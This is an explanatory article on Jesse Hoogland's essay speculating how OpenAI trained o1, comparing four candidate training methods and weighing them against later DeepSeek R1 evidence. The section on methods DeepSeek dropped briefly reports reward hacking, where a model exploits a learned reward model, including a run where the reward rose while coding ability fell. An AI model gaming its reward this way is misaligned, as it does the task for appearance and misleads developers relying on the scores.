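# Jesse Hoogland's "o1: A Technical Primer"

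## What is the post, and what was known about o1 when it appeared?

"o1: A Technical Primer" is an essay by the AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland about how OpenAI probably trained o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long line of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Hoogland published the essay on 9 December 2024 on LessWrong, a forum with a large AI safety readership, and on its sister site, the Alignment Forum. OpenAI had announced o1 three months earlier but disclosed very little about how it trained the model. Hoogland infers four candidate training methods from the few public statements, and ends with some forecasts about scaling and self-improvement. The essay contains almost no explicit argument about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Hoogland's companion notes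 and other writers cover that subject.

Hoogland claims that o1 does what he calls implicit search. The model writes a single chain of thought from start to finish, and within that text it tries an idea, detects that the idea fails and tries another. A chess engine searches explicitly, by generating possible moves, following each some way forward, comparing the results and picking one. Hoogland claims that o1 runs no such procedure when it answers a question. In Hoogland's account, o1 learned implicit search through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own attempts and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Each attempt, called a "rollout", is one complete chain of thought with its final answer. The scores come from a verifier, which can be anything that judges whether an answer is correct, such as a unit test for code or a second learned model.

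Hoogland presents all this as fact in the essay's opening but later calls it the leading theory. The later description is better because OpenAI had not published the algorithm.

Hoogland was executive director of Timaeus, a research organisation that studies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks generalise from their training data. Reasoning models were not Hoogland's main line of work. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Timaeus researchers and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team launched a nonprofit called Sequent in June 2026. Sequent has since become Resolution, with Hoogland on the founding team, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* it has merged with Timaeus.

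Hoogland credits *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a talk by Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter of Cornell University and the AI company Hugging Face, for much of the essay's structure, including the reading of OpenAI's clues and the four candidates. Rush and Ritter list their sources as conversations with experts, the public literature and rumours from social media. When a commenter asked about the finer points of the reinforcement learning, Hoogland recommended the talk and described the essay as a high-level overview.

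### OpenAI's announcement

The main public document was OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, dated 12 September 2024. Its headline results came from the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o, OpenAI's existing general model, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem.

Two scatter plots accompanied the figures, and Hoogland put them near the top of the essay. Both plot AIME accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale. The first shows the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, and the second shows test-time compute, which is the compute used while answering. For a reasoning model, that mostly means the length of the chain of thought. Accuracy rises steadily with compute in both plots.

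*Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024), published on release day, reports that OpenAI advised developers to budget around 25,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning for suitable prompts. OpenAI also raised the output cap to 32,768 tokens for o1-preview, compared with 16,384 for GPT-4o. Customers paid for the reasoning tokens but could not see them.

Hoogland's name for the second plot is a test-time scaling law. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* gives the plain reading: accuracy rises at a constant rate with the logarithm of test-time compute. If ten times the compute buys a certain number of percentage points, the next equal gain costs ten times as much again. A 2026 textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), combines the two plots into one formula:

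$$\text{Accuracy} \approx f(\alpha \log C_{\text{train}} + \beta \log C_{\text{test}})$$

Here the two C's are training and test-time compute, and α and β measure how much each contributes. If f is increasing, accuracy stays the same as long as the sum in brackets does, so a developer who multiplies test-time compute by k can divide training compute by k^(β/α) without losing accuracy. The formula is a schematic, with no fitted values for α and β, and OpenAI's first plot covers only the reinforcement learning part of training. But the formula does capture why people got excited, which is that one kind of compute can substitute for the other.

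Games show most clearly how much training compute a little extra test-time compute can replace. *Late o1 Thoughts* (Irpan, 2024), published five days before Hoogland's essay, discusses a plot of this trade-off for the board game Hex, where the two axes differ by a factor of 10^8. Irpan compared it to choosing between spending a million dollars more on training and spending one cent more per query. Hex is an ideal case because the rules settle who has won. Irpan suspected the exchange rate was worse by several orders of magnitude on messier problems, but still thought any serious researcher should check.

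Some questions do not benefit at all from extra thinking. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1 and had earlier built poker programs, gave two examples in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. A person who does not know the capital of Bhutan will not get it by thinking for two years. More time does help with a Sudoku, because a solver can work through possibilities and will recognise the solution on reaching it. Extra thinking helps when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Brown also conceded that returns diminish as thinking gets longer.

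### The clues and how far to trust them

Hoogland, following Rush, draws three conclusions from one sentence of OpenAI's announcement. In that sentence, OpenAI wrote that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to get o1 to "think productively using its chain of thought" and described the training as "highly data-efficient".

Hoogland infers from "chain of thought" that the search happens inside one stream of text, with no search program around it. From "reinforcement learning" he infers that o1 learned from its own varied attempts, which were scored during training, rather than from fixed correct answers as in ordinary supervised training. He takes "data-efficient" to mean that training needed relatively few human-labelled examples, though it could still have used enormous numbers of tokens and a great deal of compute. Rush and Ritter read the last two phrases more concretely, to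 mean that the training signal came from problems with checkable answers and that the set of problems was bounded. Hoogland adds that o1 follows the existing way of building language models. OpenAI started from a pretrained model and changed what came afterwards, so the novelty was more in data and training than in architecture.

Hoogland's thesis depends on the first inference, which the sentence alone does not establish. A company could train a model to reason well in a chain of thought and also run a search over many such chains. Rush and Ritter list "single final language model" on a slide headed "Current Assumptions". The announcement's test results offer some support for the inference. o1 scored 74% on the AIME with single attempts, so one chain of thought was enough for most of the gain over GPT-4o. But OpenAI also reached 93% by sampling 1,000 attempts per problem and ranking them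 with a learned scoring function. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, OpenAI gave a version of o1 extra training in programming, used it to generate many candidate programs, and selected 50 per problem to submit. These submissions scored 213 points, while a random selection would have averaged 156. OpenAI therefore had ways of selecting among attempts that improved results, but Hoogland denies that the released model depended on them.

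The second set of clues concerns o1's behaviour. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try a different approach when the current one fails. Hoogland calls these behaviours error correction, factoring and backtracking, and requires any proposed training method to be able to produce them. Brown said the team had been planning how to enable such behaviours when the model turned out to be "figuring [it] out on its own". Hoogland concludes from this remark that any theory in which OpenAI deliberately programmed the behaviours in is wrong.

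In the Sequoia Capital interview, Brown recalled long discussions about how to get a model to backtrack. Eventually the team tried letting it think for longer, as a baseline, and the abilities appeared "almost emergently". Hunter Lightman, a colleague who had spent years trying to improve models at mathematics, had doubted that a system built to predict the next token would ever backtrack. Then a newly trained model beat all the team's purpose-built systems on mathematics tests, and Lightman found passages in its chains of thought where it declared a step wrong and went back. He also mentioned that the training method had by then gone through "a bunch of fixes and changes". These accounts are good evidence that nobody wrote a backtracking rule, but weaker evidence about what the training data contained, and the word "almost" suggests the abilities may not have been entirely emergent.

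One commenter on the essay objected to drawing conclusions from the announcement, because announcements are marketing and engineers who complain about inaccuracies in marketing copy often get ignored. The commenter thought outright lies were unlikely, but that someone could have asked whether a generous reading of the results supported the claim that the model corrects its mistakes, and been told that it did, in a sense equally true of every language model since GPT-2.

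The person replying pointed to the eight reasoning samples that OpenAI had published with the announcement, but granted that OpenAI might have cherry-picked them. In one, the model works on a cipher and starts line after line with "Alternatively" as it drops each idea for the next. In another, it works on a chemistry problem and repeatedly writes "Wait" to reconsider which formula applies. Another participant agreed with the general warning about companies but thought the cipher text showed o1 correcting itself in a way earlier GPT models essentially never did.

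The reply is right that the behaviours were real, but the samples cannot establish how training produced them, and outsiders had little other evidence. OpenAI showed users summaries and hid the raw chains of thought, partly for competitive reasons, which Willison took to mean that it did not want rivals training on the raw chains. The published samples also came from o1-preview, which was weaker than the o1 model behind the headline scores.

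### The bitter lesson, and what came before o1

Hoogland frames o1 with "the bitter lesson," the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 name for a pattern in the history of AI. Researchers like to build their own knowledge of a problem into a system. This helps for a while, but then progress stalls, and the breakthrough eventually comes from a general method that uses more computation. Sutton named two such methods, learning and search. Hoogland argues that the field had forgotten search after a decade of ever larger training runs, and that o1 brings it back. In his summary, the older scaling laws described how to turn training compute into better predictions, and the new ones describe how to turn test-time compute into better decisions.

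Game-playing programs had shown that search could improve play. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, took about 30 seconds per move, and Brown told Sequoia Capital that without that time it was noticeably worse than top humans. But its search procedure suited Go and did not work in poker. Brown was impressed that o1's way of thinking longer worked in many different domains.

Language models could already use more compute at test time in cruder ways. Hoogland describes three, each with a defect that o1 seemed to avoid. The oldest is to put worked examples into the prompt. Adding examples gives the model more text to process and usually improves its answers, but someone has to supply the examples, and good ones are expensive.

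A 2022 paper then introduced the trick of asking the model to reason "step by step". Rush and Ritter illustrate it with a problem in which three baskets each hold 9 apples, 15 oranges and 14 bananas, and a fourth holds two fewer of each. The model writes that one full basket has 38 fruits, three have 114, the fourth has 32, and the total is 146. The intermediate lines serve as a scratchpad. This method needs no human examples, but a prompt gives little control over how much reasoning the model does, and ordinary chat models start to loop or make things up when they write at great length.

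Majority vote solves the control problem. The user samples N separate attempts at the same question and takes the most common final answer. In the notation of Rush and Ritter, x is the question, z a chain of thought and y an answer, and the probability that the model arrives at y is an average over all the chains it might write:

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[\,p(y \mid x, z)\,]$$

As N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches this probability, so the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to reach. If the right answer turns up in 40% of attempts and no wrong answer turns up in more than 10%, a vote over a few dozen samples will nearly always be right, even though a single attempt usually fails. But if the right answer turns up in 30% of attempts and one particular mistake in 40%, more samples make the mistake more likely to win. This explains why majority vote quickly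 plateaus, as Hoogland notes. The attempts also don't share information, and each gets one vote regardless of how good its reasoning is.

The appendix to OpenAI's announcement has figures for single attempts and for a vote among 64. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. (The appendix puts GPT-4o's single-attempt AIME score at 9.3%, a little below the 12% in the main text.)

| Percent correct, one attempt → vote of 64 | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
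|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 → 13.4 | 44.6 → 56.7 | 74.4 → 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 → 56.1 | 73.3 → 78.3 | 77.3 → 78.0 |

On the AIME, a vote among 64 GPT-4o answers scores far below a single attempt by o1, so whatever reinforcement learning changed in the model helped far more than sampling the older model repeatedly. On the science questions, voting adds less than a point to o1's score.

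### Reception

The essay has 175 points and 19 comments in LessWrong's archive listing for December 2024, ranking fifteenth by points that month. The listing links to a YouTube video version, and there is also a podcast narration. In January 2025, Hoogland added a pointer to comments on R1, a rival reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The essay was not among the fifty best posts of 2024 chosen in LessWrong's retrospective for the year, in which users nominate, review and vote on older posts. Of 4,826 posts from 2024, users nominated 671, and 196 of those received at least one review and a positive vote total. The site chose the fifty from that group. Hoogland's post was not eligible, since the archive listing shows a review count beside every post that was reviewed and shows none beside his.

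The post has few later citations. In one LessWrong discussion of how other companies copied o1, a participant quoted Hoogland's line that OpenAI had "leaked enough bits to tightly constrain the space of possibilities" and asked whether that explained it. The reply was that the leaked details had helped, but that this was only part of the explanation. Many of the details came from people using the model rather than from the announcement, the reply said, and before the release competitors had not been sure that the work was important enough to copy.

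## Which four ways of training o1 did the post consider?

Hoogland takes "reinforcement learning" in OpenAI's announcement to mean that o1 was trained using its own attempts at problems and a verifier. The essay considers four ways the verifier could have been used: to filter the attempts (guess and check), to score them partway through (process rewards), to steer the sampling (search in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero), or to help combine several attempts into one text (learning to correct).

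A company could also keep using a verifier in the finished product to pick the best of many answers to each question. According to Hoogland, the leading theory was that OpenAI didn't do this, and that training instead "amortized" the verifier's work into the model, so that the model does directly what would otherwise take a separate search.

### The shared frame

Rush and Ritter split the chain of thought z into steps, z₁ to z_T, and add a verifier to their notation. Ver(y) is 1 if the answer y passes the check and 0 if it fails. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

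$$\sum_{x} \log \, \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[\,p(\mathrm{Ver}(y)=1 \mid x, z; \theta)\,]$$

The expectation is the model's success rate on problem x, averaged over all the chains of thought it might write. Because of the logarithm, going from 1% to 2% on a hard problem counts as much as going from 50% to 100% on an easier one. There are too many possible chains to compute the average exactly, so every method has to work from samples.

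If the model makes 16 attempts at a competition problem and 4 reach the right answer, its estimated success rate is 0.25. The four methods differ in how they use those attempts.

One commenter on the essay thought the setup was straightforward. In the commenter's version, the state is the text so far, and each action appends a short string of new tokens to it. When the model stops, it receives a reward from a ground-truth check such as unit tests or formal verification. Hoogland agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation, but he doubted the real setup was that simple because OpenAI had made no commitment to honest and straightforward interpretations.

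The commenter correctly defines the problem but doesn't specify whether the model learns from its own current attempts or from older ones, how closely training keeps the model to its starting point, or which learning algorithm updates it. Hoogland also skips these choices, though he concedes that they are the hard part.

### Guess and check

Guess and check samples N attempts, keeps the set Z that pass the verifier, and trains the model to predict the text of those attempts, just as in ordinary supervised training:

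$$\theta' = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{z \in Z} \log p(z \mid x; \theta)$$

Then it repeats the process with the updated model. In the example, the 4 correct attempts become training texts and the other 12 are discarded.

Hoogland likes that the method is simple and has precedents going back to 1995, but he thinks it is probably too computationally inefficient. The waste gets worse as problems get harder. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success, all 16 fail only about 1% of the time, but if the chance is one in a thousand, all 16 fail about 98% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the problem. The filter is also crude, because an attempt that reaches the right answer by luck goes into the training set with its mistakes included. Rush and Ritter add that they had seen no evidence that guess and check teaches a model to plan or correct itself.

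Hoogland also thinks that calling this reinforcement learning is "a bit of a stretch", but it is less of a stretch than it sounds. If the attempts come from the current model, a small training step on the successes moves the parameters in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The usual refinement is to subtract the average reward. Each of the 4 correct attempts then scores +0.75 and each of the 12 failures scores −0.25, so the model also learns from the failures. This is plain reinforcement learning on outcome rewards. Hoogland doesn't list it as a separate method, and guess and check is the closest of the four.

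### Process rewards

A process reward model scores partial attempts, unlike an outcome reward model, which scores finished ones. In Hoogland's version of this method, the reasoning model trains against those step-by-step scores. In Rush and Ritter's slightly different version, the scores guide the sampling towards better attempts, and the model then trains on the attempts that succeed. Hoogland also mentions a halfway option of using the process reward model only as a better filter for guess and check.

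Step scores are useful because they show where an attempt went wrong. Nathan Lambert, head of post-training at the research institute AI2, gave an example in September 2024 in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*. If step 9 of a solution is the first bad one, the model can restart from there. Training then has several attempts that are identical up to step 9 but earn different rewards afterwards, which makes it much easier to tell which step deserves the credit.

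Someone has to produce the step scores, and human annotators are expensive. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with sampling. Their procedure stops a solution after step t, has a model finish it N times, and uses the fraction of correct endings as the value of the step:

$$r(z_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{Ver}(y_n)$$

If developers stop one of the 16 attempts after the third step and sample 8 continuations, of which 6 succeed, the partial chain has a value of 0.75. The model's success rate from the start was 0.25, so those three steps tripled its chances. With only 8 samples, the estimate is rough (the standard error is about 0.15). The method also takes a lot of compute, since scoring every step takes 1,280 continuations if each of the 16 attempts has ten steps. Developers therefore train a process reward model to predict the values. This reward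 model also works on problems with no known answer, where sampling continuations would be useless.

Shao and colleagues also defined a cruder label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise, so a step with 6 successes out of 8 gets the same label as a step with 1 out of 8. They trained their reward model on the crude labels anyway, because they could do so with standard, unmodified language-model training.

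Both labels measure whether a particular model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. A strong model may recover from a bad step, and a weak one may fail after a good step. The 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that automatic step labels can still be worse than those from human annotators or language-model judges.

*Math-Shepherd* also includes a small comparison of the methods. The table gives the percentage of problems that two 7-billion-parameter models solved on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

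| Model and test | Before | Guess and check | Outcome rewards | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 68.5 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2 | 19.9 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 79.0 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6 | 29.9 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Step rewards do best in every row, which supports Hoogland's remark that there was evidence for them. But I would not rely on this result to explain o1, because guess and check got only 8 samples per question, the outcome rewards came from a learned model rather than an answer key, and the maximum length was 512 tokens, when OpenAI was telling developers to allow for about 25,000.

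Hoogland thinks the obvious way to build a process reward model is to use a language model, which can write out its reasoning before giving a score. One model could also alternate between solving and checking within a single text. In one of OpenAI's published samples, o1-preview considers a multiple-choice option and writes "Is that a good explanation? Hmm." Hoogland asks whether the generator or the verifier wrote this. If they are the same model, o1 could check its own work in use without a separate verifier. But Hoogland knew of no public example of a model that merges the two, and Rush and Ritter list the need to merge them as a drawback of the method. Rush and Ritter were also unsure that step scores would be enough to teach planning.

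Hoogland reports that Rush considered something involving process rewards the most likely answer, though Rush's slides don't rank the candidates. In a September post, Lambert also guessed that o1 was a generator and a process reward model in one, but he thought it rated several candidates for each step while answering, which Hoogland's leading theory rules out. Part of Lambert's evidence was that o1-preview cost $60 per million output tokens. He thought the model was no larger than GPT-4o, so something else had to explain the high price. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI had the only product of its kind and could charge more for it.

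### Search in the style of AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned board games by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested moves, a search used those suggestions to find better moves, and the network then trained on the results, which improved the next round of search. The language-model version searches for good chains of thought, checks the final answers, and trains both the model and the guide that steers the search. After enough rounds, the model should be able to write good chains of thought without the search.

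The simpler kind of search is beam search. At each step the model proposes several next steps, the guide scores them, and the search keeps only the best. With room for 16 candidates, it might keep the best 4, sample 4 continuations of each, and score the new 16. It would keep the partial chain worth 0.75 ahead of the one worth 0.25. The guide can be a process reward model or the sampled continuations themselves. Beam search's weakness is that it permanently drops any line of reasoning that looks bad early on.

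Monte Carlo tree search is more forgiving. It walks down the tree of partial chains it has already explored, adds a few possible next steps (about five, in Rush and Ritter's description), picks one at random and runs it to the end. Then it goes back up the branch and updates two counts for every partial chain on the way: N, the number of visits, and w, the number of successes. The next walk down favours the partial chains with the highest value of

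$$\frac{w(z_{1:t})}{N(z_{1:t})} + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(z_{1:t-1})}{N(z_{1:t})}}$$

The first term is the success rate so far. The second is a bonus for chains the search has rarely tried, and α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the partial chain with 6 successes in 8 visits has one sibling, with 1 success in 2 visits, so their parent has 10 visits. With α = 1, the first chain scores 0.75 + 0.54 = 1.29 and its sibling scores 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57, so the search tries the sibling next, despite its lower success rate. With α = 0.2, the scores are 0.86 and 0.71, and the search tries the first chain again.

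Hoogland calls these methods the most exciting and the most frightening of the four. They had produced the most famous results in reinforcement learning, and they can use almost unlimited compute in training. He also thought tree search might better explain why o1 backtracks. But the methods are complex and computationally demanding, and open researchers had not had much success with them on language models. Rush and Ritter add that keeping many unfinished chains open is also computationally demanding, and they count OpenAI's comments and the rumours as evidence against o1 having been trained this way.

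Text also differs from games in a basic way. A Go player has a few hundred legal moves, while the next step in a chain of thought could be almost anything. Rush and Ritter cite AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, as a modern relative of AlphaZero, but AlphaProof works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. Ordinary prose has no such checker and no clear boundaries between steps.

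The backtracking argument is weaker than it looks. A tree search does back out of dead ends, but the winning path through the tree contains none of them. If a model trains only on winning paths, nothing in that training teaches it to write "Wait". To get backtracking into the text, the developer has to include the failed branches in the training examples too, which turns the method into learning to correct.

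### Learning to correct

This method makes training examples out of mistakes. Hoogland quotes a recipe from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. The recipe is to take a failed chain of thought, cut it at a random point, insert "wait, that's wrong. What if...", add more failed ideas and finish with a correct one. The result is a text in which the author appears to make mistakes, notice them and eventually succeed. The model can train on it in the normal way.

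In the running example, the 12 failures that guess and check threw away can now each be paired with each of the 4 successes, which gives 48 combinations before counting the different places to cut. But ordinary training on the whole text also teaches the model to make the mistake the text begins with, unless the developer excludes that part from the training signal.

Rush and Ritter describe several methods related to this one. One pairs a bad chain with a similar but better one and trains the model to improve on the bad one. The model may learn to ignore the bad chain and just write the good one, or to fix the kinds of mistakes in the examples rather than the kinds it makes itself. Another, "stream of search", runs a tree search and writes out the whole exploration, including dead ends, as one long text. In a third, the model starts from a failed attempt and the verifier rewards it for recovering.

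Hoogland thought learning to correct was unlikely, because it "directly contradicts" the report that error correction and backtracking were emergent. But Deciphr AI's *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling (o1)*, a machine-made summary of Rush's talk, quotes Rush as saying that many of the experts consulted were convinced that something like learning to correct was behind o1.

A later experiment shows why the contradiction is not so direct. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. (For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%. Before this training, Qwen checked its work and backtracked, while Llama rarely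 did.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained Llama on written examples of backtracking and similar habits before the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched or beat Qwen, even when all the examples ended in wrong answers, so the improvement didn't come just from learning correct solutions. Examples filled with meaningless placeholder tokens didn't help. During reinforcement learning, Llama's backtracking and checking increased further, while some of the other habits from the examples faded.

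So OpenAI could have put a few spliced monologues into o1's early training and then used reinforcement learning to turn a rare habit into a constant one. A researcher might fairly call that emergent. But the same experiment shows that splicing isn't always necessary, since Qwen learned to backtrack without it. Brown's account to Sequoia Capital is also some evidence against splicing. He said that backtracking turned up in a baseline, which would be an odd way to describe a model trained on hand-made backtracking. Hoogland had good reason to doubt Gwern's recipe, but not to dismiss the whole family of methods. Rewarding a model for recovering from a failed attempt leaves it to find its own way of recovering, which fits "emergent" quite well.

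### Automatic or learned verifiers

Hoogland thought the verifier was probably a learned reward model, though he allowed for automatic checks such as unit tests. OpenAI's published research suggested this, and Rush and Ritter's slides describe the company as mainly interested in learned verifiers. A commenter called Kei instead guessed that a substantial amount of the checking, perhaps most of it, was automatic and used code, mathematics and standardised test questions.

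Kei's first piece of evidence was that o1 had improved a lot in subjects with clear right answers and hardly at all in creative writing. That fits automatic checking, but it would also fit a learned verifier. Brown's point about Sudoku, that extra thinking helps when a solution is easy to recognise, would explain the pattern in either case.

The second piece of evidence is better. Kei pointed out that Lambert had trained models with automatic checks alone, without anyone scoring the individual steps, and found that they wrote things like "wait, let me check my work". Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (December 2024) that this behaviour appeared when his team continued training well past the point where it was useful for a general-purpose model. This weakens the objection that training on outcomes alone had never been seen to teach self-correction, although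 a model that repeatedly writes "let me check that" has not necessarily become good at checking.

Rush raised another problem with learned verifiers in the talk. According to Deciphr AI, bizarre solutions can confuse them, so sampling more attempts eventually stops helping or even makes results worse. An answer key doesn't have this weakness. Automatic checks can also work for problems without a single known answer. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives code and precise instructions as examples, where a short program can recognise many different correct responses. The book names o1 as the first model to use this kind of training successfully, which agrees with Kei, though Lambert was also an outsider.

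By December, Lambert had abandoned his September theory. In his new post, he concludes that OpenAI could have built o1 without process rewards or tree search. OpenAI could have produced even the test-time scaling plot without search, by sampling many answers, grouping them by length and plotting the accuracy of each group. Most of the training signal would come from checkable final answers. When an answer was wrong, another language model could find the faulty step and supply a better one for o1 to continue from. Lambert describes this as a mixture of "guess and check" and "learning to correct", the two methods that Hoogland had thought least promising.

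## Which of the four did later evidence favour?

In January 2025, six weeks after Hoogland's essay, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored about as well as o1 in mathematics, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. Hoogland commented on 21 January that R1 suggested the answer might be the simplest approach, guess and check, with no need for process reward models or tree search. But in the essay he had called guess and check probably too computationally inefficient.

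Hoogland was right about what R1 didn't use, but "guess and check" doesn't quite describe what it did use. Guess and check discards failed attempts, whereas DeepSeek's most striking result came from plain reinforcement learning on outcome rewards, which also learns from failures. The essay hadn't listed that method. There is also much less evidence about o1 itself than about R1.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

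The cleanest experiment was R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek built on the way to R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the company applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. It skipped the usual step of first fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would restrict what the model tried.

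The prompt told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program then scored each attempt on the correctness of its answer and on its format, weighted equally, but not on the quality of its reasoning. For mathematics, it compared the final answer with a reference answer, and for code, it ran tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

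The model made 16 attempts at each question. Over 10,400 training steps, its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, slightly above o1's 74.4%. Taking a majority vote raised accuracy to 86.7%. The chains of thought grew steadily longer during training, although the reward did not depend on length. Kei guessed that automatic checks supplied most of o1's training signal, which was entirely true of R1-Zero.

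### GRPO and the missing fifth method

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If the G attempts in a group earn rewards r₁ to r_G, attempt i gets the "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

In the competition problem from earlier, 4 of the 16 attempts were right. If every attempt follows the format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out. Without it, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, with the 12 failures together carrying as much weight as the 4 successes.

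The full objective adds two brakes:

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big[ \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_i \Big]$$

ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model would write attempt i, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. The clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1 in a single update. Dᵢ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek kept β at just 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could end up far from where it started.

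Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes a lot of weight. If only 1 attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is +3.87, and the 15 failures get −0.26 each. But if all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, as with guess and check. A model that solves 15.6% of problems like this one will fail all 16 attempts only about 7% of the time, so DeepSeek's large base model was good enough to get started, but its smaller ones weren't. *DeepSeek-R1* describes early runs with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters that produced no meaningful gain on the AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

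Guess and check in Hoogland's sense does appear in the training of R1, the finished product. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 in stages:

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% |
| R1, first version | Supervised training on a few thousand readable chains of thought | 59.0% |
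| R1, second version | Reinforcement learning | 74.0% |
| R1, third version | Supervised training on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | 79.8% |

For the third version, DeepSeek sampled several answers per question from a model that had been through the first round of reinforcement learning and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, then fine-tuned the original base model on the combined set. This version scored four points higher than the second. So a round of guess and check worked well once the attempts were good, but R1-Zero had reached almost the same score without such a round.

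### Was it data-efficient?

Hoogland took "highly data-efficient" in OpenAI's announcement to mean that o1 needed few human-labelled examples but perhaps a great many tokens. R1-Zero also gives a way to test this reading. It trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, for a total of 332,800. *DeepSeek-R1* puts this at 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions, though the paper's table of training data lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions. The model made 16 attempts at a question each time it came up, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

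On the larger count, that is roughly 25 attempts per question. Humans had to supply only questions with checkable answers, not written-out reasoning. The run took 512 GPUs a little over eight days, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000, excluding pretraining. The essay's concern about inefficiency turned out to be misplaced, at least for a method that also learns from failures. This doesn't show what OpenAI meant by the phrase, but plain outcome-based training would have been enough to justify it.

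### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

DeepSeek also tried the two methods that had looked more sophisticated in December. It gave three reasons for abandoning process rewards. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. A learned process reward model is also open to reward hacking, in which the reasoning model finds unintended ways to score well, and retraining the reward model in response takes more compute. DeepSeek found such models useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra compute in large-scale training. Shao and Xu, who had found step rewards superior in the small *Math-Shepherd* experiments, were both on the R1 team.

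The tree search attempt followed AlphaZero's approach. DeepSeek had the model mark off its reasoning steps with tags, and a value model (a network that predicts how promising a partial answer is) guided the search. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so DeepSeek capped the number explored from each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also couldn't get its value model to keep improving on text, which is how AlphaGo had improved.

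The same difficulty explains part of GRPO's appeal. PPO, the older standard algorithm, trains a value model to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt, and GRPO does not. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that this prediction gets harder as chains of thought get longer, because the model being trained may later retract what it has written. PPO with its default settings did considerably worse than GRPO on competition mathematics. It nearly matched GRPO when DeepSeek set one parameter to the value at which PPO relies least on those intermediate predictions.

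These are one company's early failures, reported without figures, and DeepSeek warns that they don't prove the methods unworkable. Its case against learned reward models is better documented. In R1's last training stage, DeepSeek used a learned model to score helpfulness, and in one run the reward kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming problems. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

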